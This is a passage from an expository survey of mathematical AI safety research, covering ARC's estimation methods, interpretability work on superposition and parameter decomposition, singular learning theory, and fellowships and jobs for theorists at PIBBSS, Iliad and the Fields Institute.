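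Their alternative does not need to find one. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part along a direction that makes the target token more likely and a remainder. It then assumes the two parts are independent and pairs every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 inputs yield 100 million combinations. In the experiments, both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the alternative can give biased estimates because it makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Uncorrelated parts are guaranteed to be independent only under stronger conditions, for example if the activations are jointly Gaussian.

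ARC then turned to simpler networks and a sharper goal, as Hilton explained in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. The goal is the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, where c is a question and x a random input. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of Var(M)/N. The conjecture says that some explanation π, of about the same length as θ or shorter, lets an estimator G achieve

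E_c[(G(θ, π, c) − E_x M(c, x))²] ≤ (1/N) · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

in about the time that N runs would take. The question c is there to prevent cheating. Without it, π could simply contain the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Loosely, a mechanistic estimate cannot rely on the assumption that untried inputs resemble the ones tried. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs out of a possible 2ⁿ. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, and it can rise to 1 only if π contains a reason. ARC does not expect people to be able to read π, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. Circuits researchers, by contrast, want an account that a person can follow.

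### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had its first clear success in May 2026, with plain layered networks (MLPs) whose weights are random. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates such a network's average output without running the network. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances, covariances and higher-order versions of these, called cumulants, for each layer in turn. For example, if a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output after ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

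At a fixed depth and large width n, the method matches the error of sampling in roughly 1/n of the time. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare outputs. With about as much arithmetic as N samples take, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It still often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu opened a public contest to improve on the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

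All this depends on the weights being random. Training can create specific high-order correlations that matter a great deal, and the method ignores most of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to update an explanation at every training step, so that it includes new structure as it forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC physicist Mike Winer wrote that the team did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" and that continued failure on this part of the plan would be "a huge red flag".

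Winer also discussed an objection from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless. He replied that ARC would watch the training process, while the structure is still forming, which would answer the objection if the method existed. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three posts on other obstacles, written by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the team's work obsolete.

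The newest result concerns ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. The squared error of sampling with N samples shrinks as 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. In other words, ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reports estimators that do this for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original, weaker conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always at least match sampling, is still open.

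### Looking for parts in the parameters

Understanding a network also requires knowing its parts, which superposition makes hard to find. The 2022 toy model stored features in superposition, and in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan asked whether a network could also compute with them. In their task, the network is given m true-or-false features, only a few of which are true at once, and must compute for every pair whether both are true.

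A neuron that outputs max(0, x_i + x_j − 1) computes whether features i and j are both true. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, so using one neuron per pair takes about 50 million neurons. A design with fewer neurons connects each neuron to a random selection of features. The neuron outputs max(0, t − 1), where t is the number of those features that are true. To check whether features i and j are both true, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. If both are true and no others are, each of these neurons outputs 1. If only one feature is true, each outputs 0. Errors arise when a neuron is also connected to a third true feature, which seldom happens when few features are true.

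Hänni and his co-authors proved that a layer whose width grows roughly as √m, where m is the number of features, is enough even if the input features are in superposition. They also extended the result to other sparse logical circuits. For 10,000 features, √m is 100, but the real width would be larger because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

The team designed the network by hand, so it is unclear whether training ever produces anything like it. Their partial answer was that randomly initialised networks probably already behave in much the same way. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls the team's result "important and elegant" and adds lower bounds on the size of such a network, which the team had not attempted. None of this shows that a trained language model computes in this way. If one does, its neurons will be poor units of explanation,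 because each takes part in a great many operations.

Many researchers had instead turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) lists several faults in this approach. The rewritten activations differ significantly from the originals, the directions do not seem to be the network's natural units, and their geometry goes unexplained. The paper's alternative, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits up the parameters themselves:

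W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Many useless splits satisfy this equation. For example, W/2 + W/2 does, but every input then requires both halves. APD therefore also optimizes for simple components and for using as few of them as possible on each input.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) found APD impractical because it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. In the paper's version, each component is a rank-one matrix, and a learned function estimates how much each component matters on a given input. This version worked on slightly larger models and was better than APD at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then applied the approach to small transformers.

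The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026), is for language models and sets a stricter standard. The components that an input does not need must be removable in any combination, not only all at once. For example, if two components contribute +5 and −5 to an output, removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output.

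This is fast progress for a method that was limited to toy models at the start of 2025. But splitting a large model into plausible parts is much easier than explaining all of a small one. Hilton (2026) published *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC had been studying. The largest network ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, it had not fully understood one with 432.

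### Who hires for this work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the clearest example of an employer that wants theorists. In September 2026 its team page listed five full-time researchers and one person in operations. MATS, a large fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, profiles the researchers on its page for ARC's stream, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. According to these profiles, Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, Victor Lecomte did research in computational complexity at Stanford, and Winer comes from statistical physics. Wilson Wu had worked on compact proofs, and Christiano's doctorate is in statistical learning theory. MATS also reports that George Robinson, a former member, studied algebraic number theory at Oxford and hopes to lead a group in London on the same agenda.

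The Alignment Research Center (ARC) advertises for people with these backgrounds. According to its hiring page, most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, and experience with machine learning is welcome but not required. Candidates usually start with a visiting post of about ten weeks. ARC requires its MATS fellows to have mathematical maturity and the background of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. It prefers people who can do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements", and basic engineering experience is optional. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a more informal route, a two-week visit at Winer's invitation.

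The research uses the training of mathematicians and physicists. ARC's method for one of its test problems relies on Hermite polynomials, and the team generalised the method with ideas from representation theory, two subjects few engineers would know.

There are few posts, though. Five researchers are about half of the ten full-time equivalents that MIRI's agent foundations work had at the end, and *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside survey of the field, estimates that one to ten people work on ARC's approach. Hiring has also been unsteady, and a round for theorists ended in a pause in January 2024, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*.

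Christiano, back as ARC's executive director, expects it to grow rapidly and plans another hiring round for researchers within months. Four of the nine people who signed the December 4 note were not on the September staff list, so ARC already has collaborators beyond its full-time team. Other employers have taken up parts of the work. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey did theirs at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Resolution includes heuristic arguments among its research areas.

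ARC is also recruiting someone to lead the automation of its research, which may change what it needs from theorists. One task it offers MATS fellows is finding counterexamples to proposed algorithms, and an AI model produced the counterexample ARC announced in December.

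## From 2022: fellowships for natural and complex-systems scientists

In 2021 Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). They wanted to bring in scientists who had never worked on AI, such as neuroscientists, ecologists and physicists, and find out what their fields could contribute to alignment. PIBBSS was meant for a much wider group than ARC, which hires a few people who already have the mathematics it needs.

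Brains, ant colonies and economies all take in information and adapt to it, and scientists have studied them for much longer than they have studied neural networks. If intelligent behavior has common principles, some of that knowledge should carry over to AI. PIBBSS called this idea a bet and tried to notice where the analogy fails. Matthew Lutz, a fellow in 2023, had studied the collective behavior of army ants. He ran experiments to see whether groups of language models gain abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks.

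### The first cohort

The first fellowship ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Fellows received $3,000 a month and help with travel and housing. They spent six weeks beforehand reading about AI risk, then worked on a project with an alignment researcher. About five were philosophers, four came from physics or complex systems, and four from neuroscience or cognitive science. There were also about three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist.

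About five of the fellows worked on agent foundations, at a time when MIRI was not expanding its team. PIBBSS found that these projects, along with others on complex systems and the nature of minds, made progress most consistently. Decision theorists and information theorists already ask similar questions in similar terms, so the projects needed little translation between fields.

Projects on current machine learning were harder. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to training must first work out what in a neural network corresponds to a gene or an organism, and there is no agreed answer. Most of the fellows who got past this problem already knew some machine learning. There were only a handful of projects, but they suggested that moving straight from biology or philosophy into an interpretability job would be difficult.

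The organisers estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress and that the fellowship significantly affected 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment before. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The organisers were evaluating their own programme, and it was too early to know who would stay in the field. They acknowledged that fellows published too little during the programme, and suspected that academic habits were partly to blame, because fellows aimed for finished papers when a forum post would have shared the idea sooner.

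### Which fellows did mathematics

*Retrospective* (Ammann and Nešić, 2024), by the two organisers of the 2023 fellowship, describes all 18 of that year's projects. The typical fellow was finishing a doctorate or working as a postdoc, and had about three more years of research experience than the typical 2022 fellow. On a generous count, seven projects were mainly mathematical or built on formal models. Two were about law or policy, and the other nine were philosophy or experiments with language models.

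Martín Soto's project was agent foundations of the kind MIRI did, and his mentor was Abram Demski, who still worked there. It concerned *updateless* decision theory. In a standard puzzle from this area, a reliable predictor looks at a remote digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects that you would have paid $100 had the digit been even. If the digit is even, it asks you for the $100. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying is worth

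½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

If you compute the digit first and find that it is even, paying only loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that looked best beforehand. But it is hard to decide how early the agent should choose its policy. If it has computed almost nothing, it cannot tell good policies from bad ones, and if it has already computed the digit, it sees no reason to pay. Soto looked for an algorithm that handles this problem. He found one with many of the properties he wanted, but it lacked some important ones. He also charted which of those properties conflict. In a testimonial that PIBBSS later used for fundraising, Demski gave Soto a 20% chance of going on to "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die".

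Guillaume Corlouer tested singular learning theory, which describes how an ideal Bayesian learner behaves when many parameter settings give the same function. Real networks learn by gradient descent, so it is unclear how far the theory applies to them. Corlouer simulated gradient descent on models with only one or two dimensions. The simulations matched the theory's predictions when descent moved from an ordinary region into a singular one, but seemed to conflict with them when descent got stuck in a singular region.

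Gabriel Weil, a law professor in the same cohort, proposed changes to liability law for harm done by AI. A company that causes a large enough catastrophe cannot pay for it, so ordinary damages give it too little reason to be careful. His proposal combined strict liability, under which the victim need not prove negligence, with punitive damages. The other policy project, by Sammy Martin, covered how advanced AI could be misused and strategies for governing it. Both projects are AI safety work, but neither provided a place for a researcher inclined toward mathematical or physical theory.

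The 2024 fellowship moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety groups. None of its 12 listed projects was about law, economics or policy, although one fellow was a journalist. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year, the projects also dealt more with existing AI systems. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at Toronto, derived further terms in one of the central formulas of singular learning theory. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders and found that their features are not active independently of each other. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens would be active together on 0.01%. Clarke also found that how often features occur together follows a heavy-tailed distribution.

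Six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them at least 7 out of 10. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is respectable for three months' work in a new field.

### Longer places, and more money

In late 2023 PIBBSS began recruiting research affiliates at $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to twelve. It expected to take between two and six, and hoped eventually to offer some of them permanent positions. By about the end of 2024 it had six. One was Fernando Rosas, an expert on complex systems with more than 125 published articles, who had earlier looked at AI and seen mostly engineers making models bigger. Another was Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who later founded Simplex, a research organisation that applies computational mechanics to neural networks.

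Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained why in a comment on its fundraising page. He thought it had a decent record of helping experienced academics find new approaches to AI safety, and gave Shai, Soto and Weil as examples. Kidd wrote that "Connectors", MATS's term for people who link theory to experiment and start new agendas, ideally need 12 to 24 months of training, that MATS was too short to provide it, and that the job market had little demand for them. By his estimate, a PIBBSS fellowship is also far too short, and only the affiliate programme came close to being long enough.

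Kidd's main criticism was that PIBBSS seemed to be drifting from unusual basic research towards mainstream interpretability. He saw that this might make PIBBSS easier to fund, but thought it would be a mistake and urged the organisation to "embrace the weird". He also wanted it to publish how it chose applicants and research topics.

The 2024 projects give his worry some support. But PIBBSS also criticized interpretability researchers, complaining on the same page that they did too little to rule out chance as an explanation for their results and relied too much on labels that sound right. It wanted more theory than most interpretability teams and more experiments than MIRI or ARC.

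PIBBSS dropped the closing retreat from its 2024 fellowship to save money, and Gavin Leech, a former volunteer on its admissions team, believed that it usually had less than a year's funding in hand. Its funding improved in April 2025, when Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, recommended three grants for the fellowship totalling $1,686,290. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists them under "capacity building". The grants paid to bring academics into the field but did not create permanent research jobs for them.

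PIBBSS has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, though the fellowship keeps the old name. For the London fellowship of June to September 2026, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month and housing support. For a cohort of about 20 planned in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, it offered $3,000 a month, accommodation, a return flight and meals on working days. The programme is for people with a doctorate or postdoctoral experience, or the equivalent, in almost any relevant field from mathematics to media studies. Applicants do not need a project, because the programme helps them develop one and find a mentor over several rounds of interviews (PIBBSS, 2026).

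PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* has not grown in the same way. In early 2026 it paid a higher salary, $6,000 to $10,000 a month, but was not taking new affiliates.

### Two-year posts in Toronto

The longest posts to come out of this work are two-year postdoctoral fellowships on the mathematics of interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. The institute advertised them with PrincInt at CAD 70,000 to 90,000 a year. Candidates need a doctorate in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience, and the posts depend on the programme's funding, according to the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI*.

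This work would use a mathematician's or physicist's training. One of the topics is mean-field theory, in which physicists replace the countless interactions in a large system with their average effect. Take a wide network with random weights and no biases, and let each weight have mean 0 and variance c/n, where n is the width. A neuron's input is then a sum of many small independent terms, so it is roughly Gaussian, with some variance v. ReLU removes the negative half, which leaves an average square of v/2. The variance one layer further on is therefore

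v′ = (c/2) v

With c = 2, the signal stays the same size throughout the network. With c = 1, its variance halves at every layer and falls to about a millionth of its original value after 20 layers, while with c = 4 it doubles at every layer and grows about a millionfold. This short calculation explains why a badly initialised deep network may never learn, but like ARC's method for random MLPs, it describes a network only before training.

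Another topic is data attribution, which asks how a model would have differed if one training example had counted for more. Suppose training has reached the parameters w* that minimise the average loss L. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, and the minimum moves at the rate

dw*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*)

Here ℓ(z, w*) is the loss on that example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The more sharply it curves, the less the minimum moves.

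The formula requires H to have an inverse, and in neural networks it often does not. For example, if a model's output depends only on the product w₁w₂, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged. The valley floor is then perfectly flat in one direction, so there is no single minimum to follow. Extending the theory to such cases takes mathematics that few engineers have learned.

### Iliad's programmes for mathematicians

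PIBBSS accepts mathematicians among others, while Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, is mainly for them. Iliad began with a conference in 2024. Its second conference, ODYSSEY, was a free five-day meeting in Berkeley in August 2025, planned for more than 100 people. Iliad (2025) listed Scott Garrabrant, formerly of MIRI, Jacob Hilton of ARC, and Adam Shai among the expected attendees. Agent foundations researchers and people who study trained networks were therefore attending the same conference and submitting papers to the same peer-reviewed proceedings. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at its third conference, in August 2026.

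Iliad and PIBBSS then ran a six-week research residency in London in January and February 2026 for people at doctoral or postdoctoral level in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. It paid $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. The call for applicants listed 35 possible directions and marked 20 as more developed, including computational mechanics and ARC's heuristic arguments. "Embedded Agency and Decision Theory", which covers MIRI's old questions, was among the other 15, so a resident who chose it would have to do more to set up a project.

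Residents had to raise the money for their own next post. Each was supposed to finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help submit to funders for another 6 to 24 months of support. The call described the funding available to academics moving into alignment as "vast". But about a year earlier, Kidd had written that large funders were turning away from agent foundations and interpretability.

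After this pilot, Iliad split the programme into a taught course, the Intensive, and a research fellowship. The Intensive lasts about a month, and students get $5,000 for travel and housing. The first, in April 2026, had 16 students from 40 applicants. Iliad mainly looks for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. In practice, the mathematical requirement was not very high. An organiser told one reader, who had taken only calculus and probability courses and had taught himself linear algebra and real analysis, that he would probably have got into the April course. Another reader asked whether a physics degree with some proof-based mathematics was enough, and was told that it was and that "Claude can fill in the rest".

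The course materials nevertheless go into some depth. Students spend a day each on singular learning theory, computational mechanics and data attribution, and another on agent foundations, including Löb's theorem and logical induction. Another day covers debate, which draws on complexity theory and has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who can check only short, simple steps. In an idealised version, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time.

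Participants generally recommended the April course, but some found the teaching uneven or were not convinced by the choice of topics. A reader of the published materials also objected to their account of rational agents. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade in a circle and end up poorer. According to the summary, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximising a utility function. The reader had good reason to dispute this, because an agent with no preference between some options can still avoid being exploited if it remembers what it has already turned down. The course does cover what happens when one drops the usual axioms, so the fault may lie more with the summary than with the teaching.

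The Iliad Fellowship is the more selective programme. It offers about three months of research with a mentor, and the fellows of September to December 2026 received $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad wants the kind of people who would do a doctorate in a mathematical subject, but does not require the degree. It selected applicants for its autumn programmes by "estimated mathematical strength" (Iliad, 2026). It then added three cohorts of fellows, all due to start before the end of the year, explaining that "timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon.

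### What happens after three months

PIBBSS counts more than 73 former fellows who found work in government, at universities or AI safety labs, or as independent researchers. That is probably nearly everyone who had taken part by early 2026, since the first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total and a fourth of the usual size would bring that to about 70. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because many fellows were already academics, and an academic who simply goes back to a university counts as a success.

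Individual careers are more informative. PrincInt features six former fellows on its website. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience to Anthropic and later mentored a PIBBSS fellow. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist, became a postdoc at Oxford. The other four are Weil; a philosophy professor; an economist who founded an organisation; and Eleni Angelou, a 2023 fellow whose listed position was another temporary fellowship, in AI governance. None of the six came from mathematics or physics. An organisation picks such people for their testimonials, so we can infer little about the average fellow from them. But their careers suggest that many of the successes had little to do with jobs for theorists.

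The fellowships count as demand because they pay people to do research, but they are short, so each cohort adds only a few person-years. Twenty fellows working for three months provide five person-years, about half of what MIRI's agent foundations team of about ten provided in one year. At three months each, the seven of 18 fellows who did mathematical work in 2023 provided less than two. PIBBSS's six affiliates probably added more paid research time than a summer cohort.

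Training also increases the number of people looking for work. Iliad scheduled six Intensives in 2026. If each had 16 students, as the first did, Iliad would have taught nearly 100 people in eight months. Many of them will want research posts, which neither the Intensive nor the Fellowship provides. Most of the 12 people strongly affected by the 2022 fellowship had not been looking for alignment jobs before it. Attracting such people is good for AI safety if they do useful work, but it does not help a theorist who was already looking for a job.

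A few of the people involved have created their own positions, as Shai did with Simplex. Liokumovich hoped his students and postdocs would work on singular learning theory, which could turn one fellowship into several university positions. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which launched in the United States in September 2026, may be a larger source of jobs. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that its scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal that July. The institute aims to develop precise methods for quantifying AI risks.

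## 2023: singular learning theory and its mathematics

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with the flat valleys that break the data attribution formula. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over about 20 years and set it out in a 2009 book. Hardly anyone in AI safety had heard of it before 2023.

### Why counting parameters fails

A common rule in statistics penalises a model for every parameter it has. With n data points, one can usually pin a parameter down to within about 1/√n. The plausible settings of d parameters therefore fill only about n^(−d/2) of the available space. Minus the logarithm of that share is

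(d/2) log n

and this is the penalty for complexity. (All logarithms here are natural, so log 1000 is about 6.9.)

By this rule, a large neural network should do badly on new examples, because it has enough parameters to memorise its training data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, notes that large networks can learn even random labels perfectly. Yet when the labels are real, the same networks usually predict new examples well.

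The rule assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function, which is false for neural networks. If a neuron contributes a · max(0, wx) to the output, doubling a and halving w changes nothing, as with the two factors in the product w₁w₂. If a is zero, w can take any value. If two neurons have the same w, only the sum of their output weights matters, so 3 and 1 give the same function as 2 and 2. Some of these freedoms exist only at particular settings, so the number of parameters that matter varies between settings.

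Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the best setting. All other models, including neural networks, are *singular*.

### Measuring the room around a solution

Watanabe replaced the count of parameters with a measure of how many good settings there are. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the lowest possible loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of settings where K(w) is at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

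V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, m is its *multiplicity*, and c is a constant. A low λ means good settings are plentiful.

Compare two models that each have two parameters between −1 and 1:

regular: K = w₁² + w₂²

singular: K = w₁²w₂²

In the regular model, the good settings form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. In the singular model, the loss is zero along both axes, and the good settings form a cross with area 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The factor √ε gives λ = ½, and the single logarithm gives m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003 and the cross has an area of 0.22, about 700 times larger.

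Measuring the volume only in a small region around one setting gives the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a measure of a trained network's complexity and describes it as roughly the number of extra bits of information about the parameters needed to halve an already small error. This is one bit near the centre of the disc and about half a bit near the centre of the cross.

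For most losses nobody can read the volume off a picture, and this is where algebraic geometry comes in. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that a suitable change of coordinates turns the loss near its minimum into a product of powers. If the loss then contains u^(2k), and the change of coordinates stretches areas in proportion to u^h, the coordinate u gives the ratio

(h + 1) / 2k

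and λ is the smallest such ratio. The regular model is a simple example. Substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²). The factor in brackets is never zero, so only u² matters and k = 1. The substitution stretches areas by |u|, so h = 1 and λ = 2/2 = 1, as before. The singular model is already a product of powers, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates. Each gives ½, and m is 2 because there is a tie. For deep networks the calculation is so hard that specialists have exact values for only a few families of models.

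### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner never settles on a single setting. It starts with a *prior* φ(w), which assigns a probability to every setting, and raises or lowers these probabilities according to how well each setting predicts the data. The result is the *posterior*. The model's overall score is its *free energy*,

Fₙ = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on n examples. The integral is the probability that the model gave to the data before it had seen any, so a low free energy is good. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same kind of integral balances the energy of a state against the number of ways to arrange it. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

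Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here w₀ is the best setting, and nLₙ(w₀) is its total loss on the data. The other two terms are the penalty for complexity. The formula leaves out a remainder that does not grow with n. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the classical penalty.

At n = 1000, log n is 6.9 and log log n is 1.9, so the complexity costs of the two small models are

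regular: 1 × 6.9 − 0 = 6.9

singular: ½ × 6.9 − 1.9 ≈ 1.5

The classical rule would give both models a penalty of 6.9, since both have two parameters. The coefficient λ also governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. The learner's average error exceeds the unavoidable error by about λ/n, which is 0.001 for the regular model and 0.0005 for the singular one.

### From a pentagon to a hexagon

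The formula also applies to separate regions within a single model. One region may contain a simple solution with a high loss, and another a complex solution with a low loss. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only like log n. The simple solution therefore has the lower free energy when there is little data, but with enough data the complex solution's free energy becomes lower, and the posterior moves to that region in a phase transition.

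In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues tested this prediction with six features and two dimensions in the toy model where Elhage's team had found pentagons. A pentagon represents five features and drops the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

The network has 18 parameters, 12 for the directions and 6 for the biases. Rotating the whole hexagon changes nothing, which leaves 17 that matter, and λ is half of that, 8.5. The pentagon also leaves the two coordinates of the unused direction and its bias free to move, so λ is 14/2 = 7. The losses are 0.0687 for the pentagon and 0.0482 for the hexagon. Chen and colleagues also added a constant for the prior, which favours small weights and so counts against the hexagon. The free energies are then

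n = 100: pentagon 42.7, hexagon 50.3

n = 1000: pentagon 120.7, hexagon 113.3

The two are equal at n = 601. To check this, the team sampled from the posterior at many values of n, using ten datasets for each, and sorted the samples by shape. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

The match is impressive for a formula that is exact only as n goes to infinity, but it depends a good deal on the constant. Without the constant, the predicted switch comes at about 445. The team acknowledged that nobody understands these lower-order terms well.

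Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by ordinary gradient descent. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the shapes they had classified, and when it dropped to a new plateau, the estimated LLC jumped. They proposed that every such transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition. Not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training, since they never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon. Most of the evidence came from runs they started near a poor solution to make transitions easier to see.

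### Estimating the coefficient by shaking the network

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a language model exactly, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They start at the trained parameters w* and take thousands of small random steps. Each step combines a move downhill on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w*, as if by a spring, and some random noise. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*)

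With 1,000 data points, n/log n is about 145, so an average rise in loss of 0.0069 gives an estimate of 1.

A physicist can see why this works by treating the loss as energy and log n/n as temperature. Each direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds, on average, half the temperature to the loss. With d such directions, the average loss rises by (d/2)(log n/n), and the estimate is d/2, the correct value. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds only a quarter of the temperature, and a perfectly flat one adds nothing.

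Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no other operation in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but it can be factored in infinitely many ways, so the landscape is highly singular. Another mathematician, Miki Aoyagi, had found the exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates agreed well with them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The team also trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. The settings that gave better accuracy on new images also gave a lower LLC, even where the training loss had fallen to zero and so was the same for each network. No exact values are available for this classifier or for the language models that researchers measured later, so only comparisons between similar networks are very informative.

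The method's estimates depend on the step size. If the steps are too small, the walk doesn't get far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make it diverge. The right size differs between networks, and most of the practical advice comes from deep linear ones. Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. This happens when the walk finds a point with lower loss than its starting point. Chen and colleagues got negative values for their most singular solutions, though the ranking was still right. A stronger spring prevents this but can obscure the shape of the landscape. Lau and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the version with a spring measures the LLC exactly.

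A deeper problem with the sampling is that the known guarantees for such random walks require the slope of the loss not to grow too fast, and even deep linear networks break this condition, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. The walk still recovers useful local information, but nobody has explained why. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling algorithms on networks with known coefficients, and the most accurate was one that rescales its steps for each parameter. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the spring "ad-hoc" and proposes a different measure of volume that needs only a few samples.

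### The meetings of 2023

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on algebraic geometry and logic, was largely responsible for linking SLT with alignment. He co-wrote both 2023 papers, whose first authors, Edmund Lau and Zhongtian Chen, were doctoral students at Melbourne. In June 2023 a workshop in Berkeley introduced SLT to alignment researchers. That month Liam Carroll, who had written his master's thesis at Melbourne on phase transitions in neural networks, published an introduction, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), with a grant from the Long Term Future Fund. Carroll warned that although the theorems were proven, their application to deep learning and alignment was "still speculative".

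A four-day workshop in Amsterdam followed in September, then a hackathon in October and a week-long conference in Oxford, which brought academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Timaeus, a research group founded that October to develop these ideas, helped to organise the events.

Few other subjects in AI safety made such direct use of a mathematician's or physicist's training. SLT takes λ from algebraic geometry, the posterior from Bayesian statistics, and free energy and phase transitions from statistical physics. Everyday use requires less of this training, because running the estimator on a network mostly takes good engineering and careful tuning, especially now that Timaeus has published code for it.

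### Skalse's criticism

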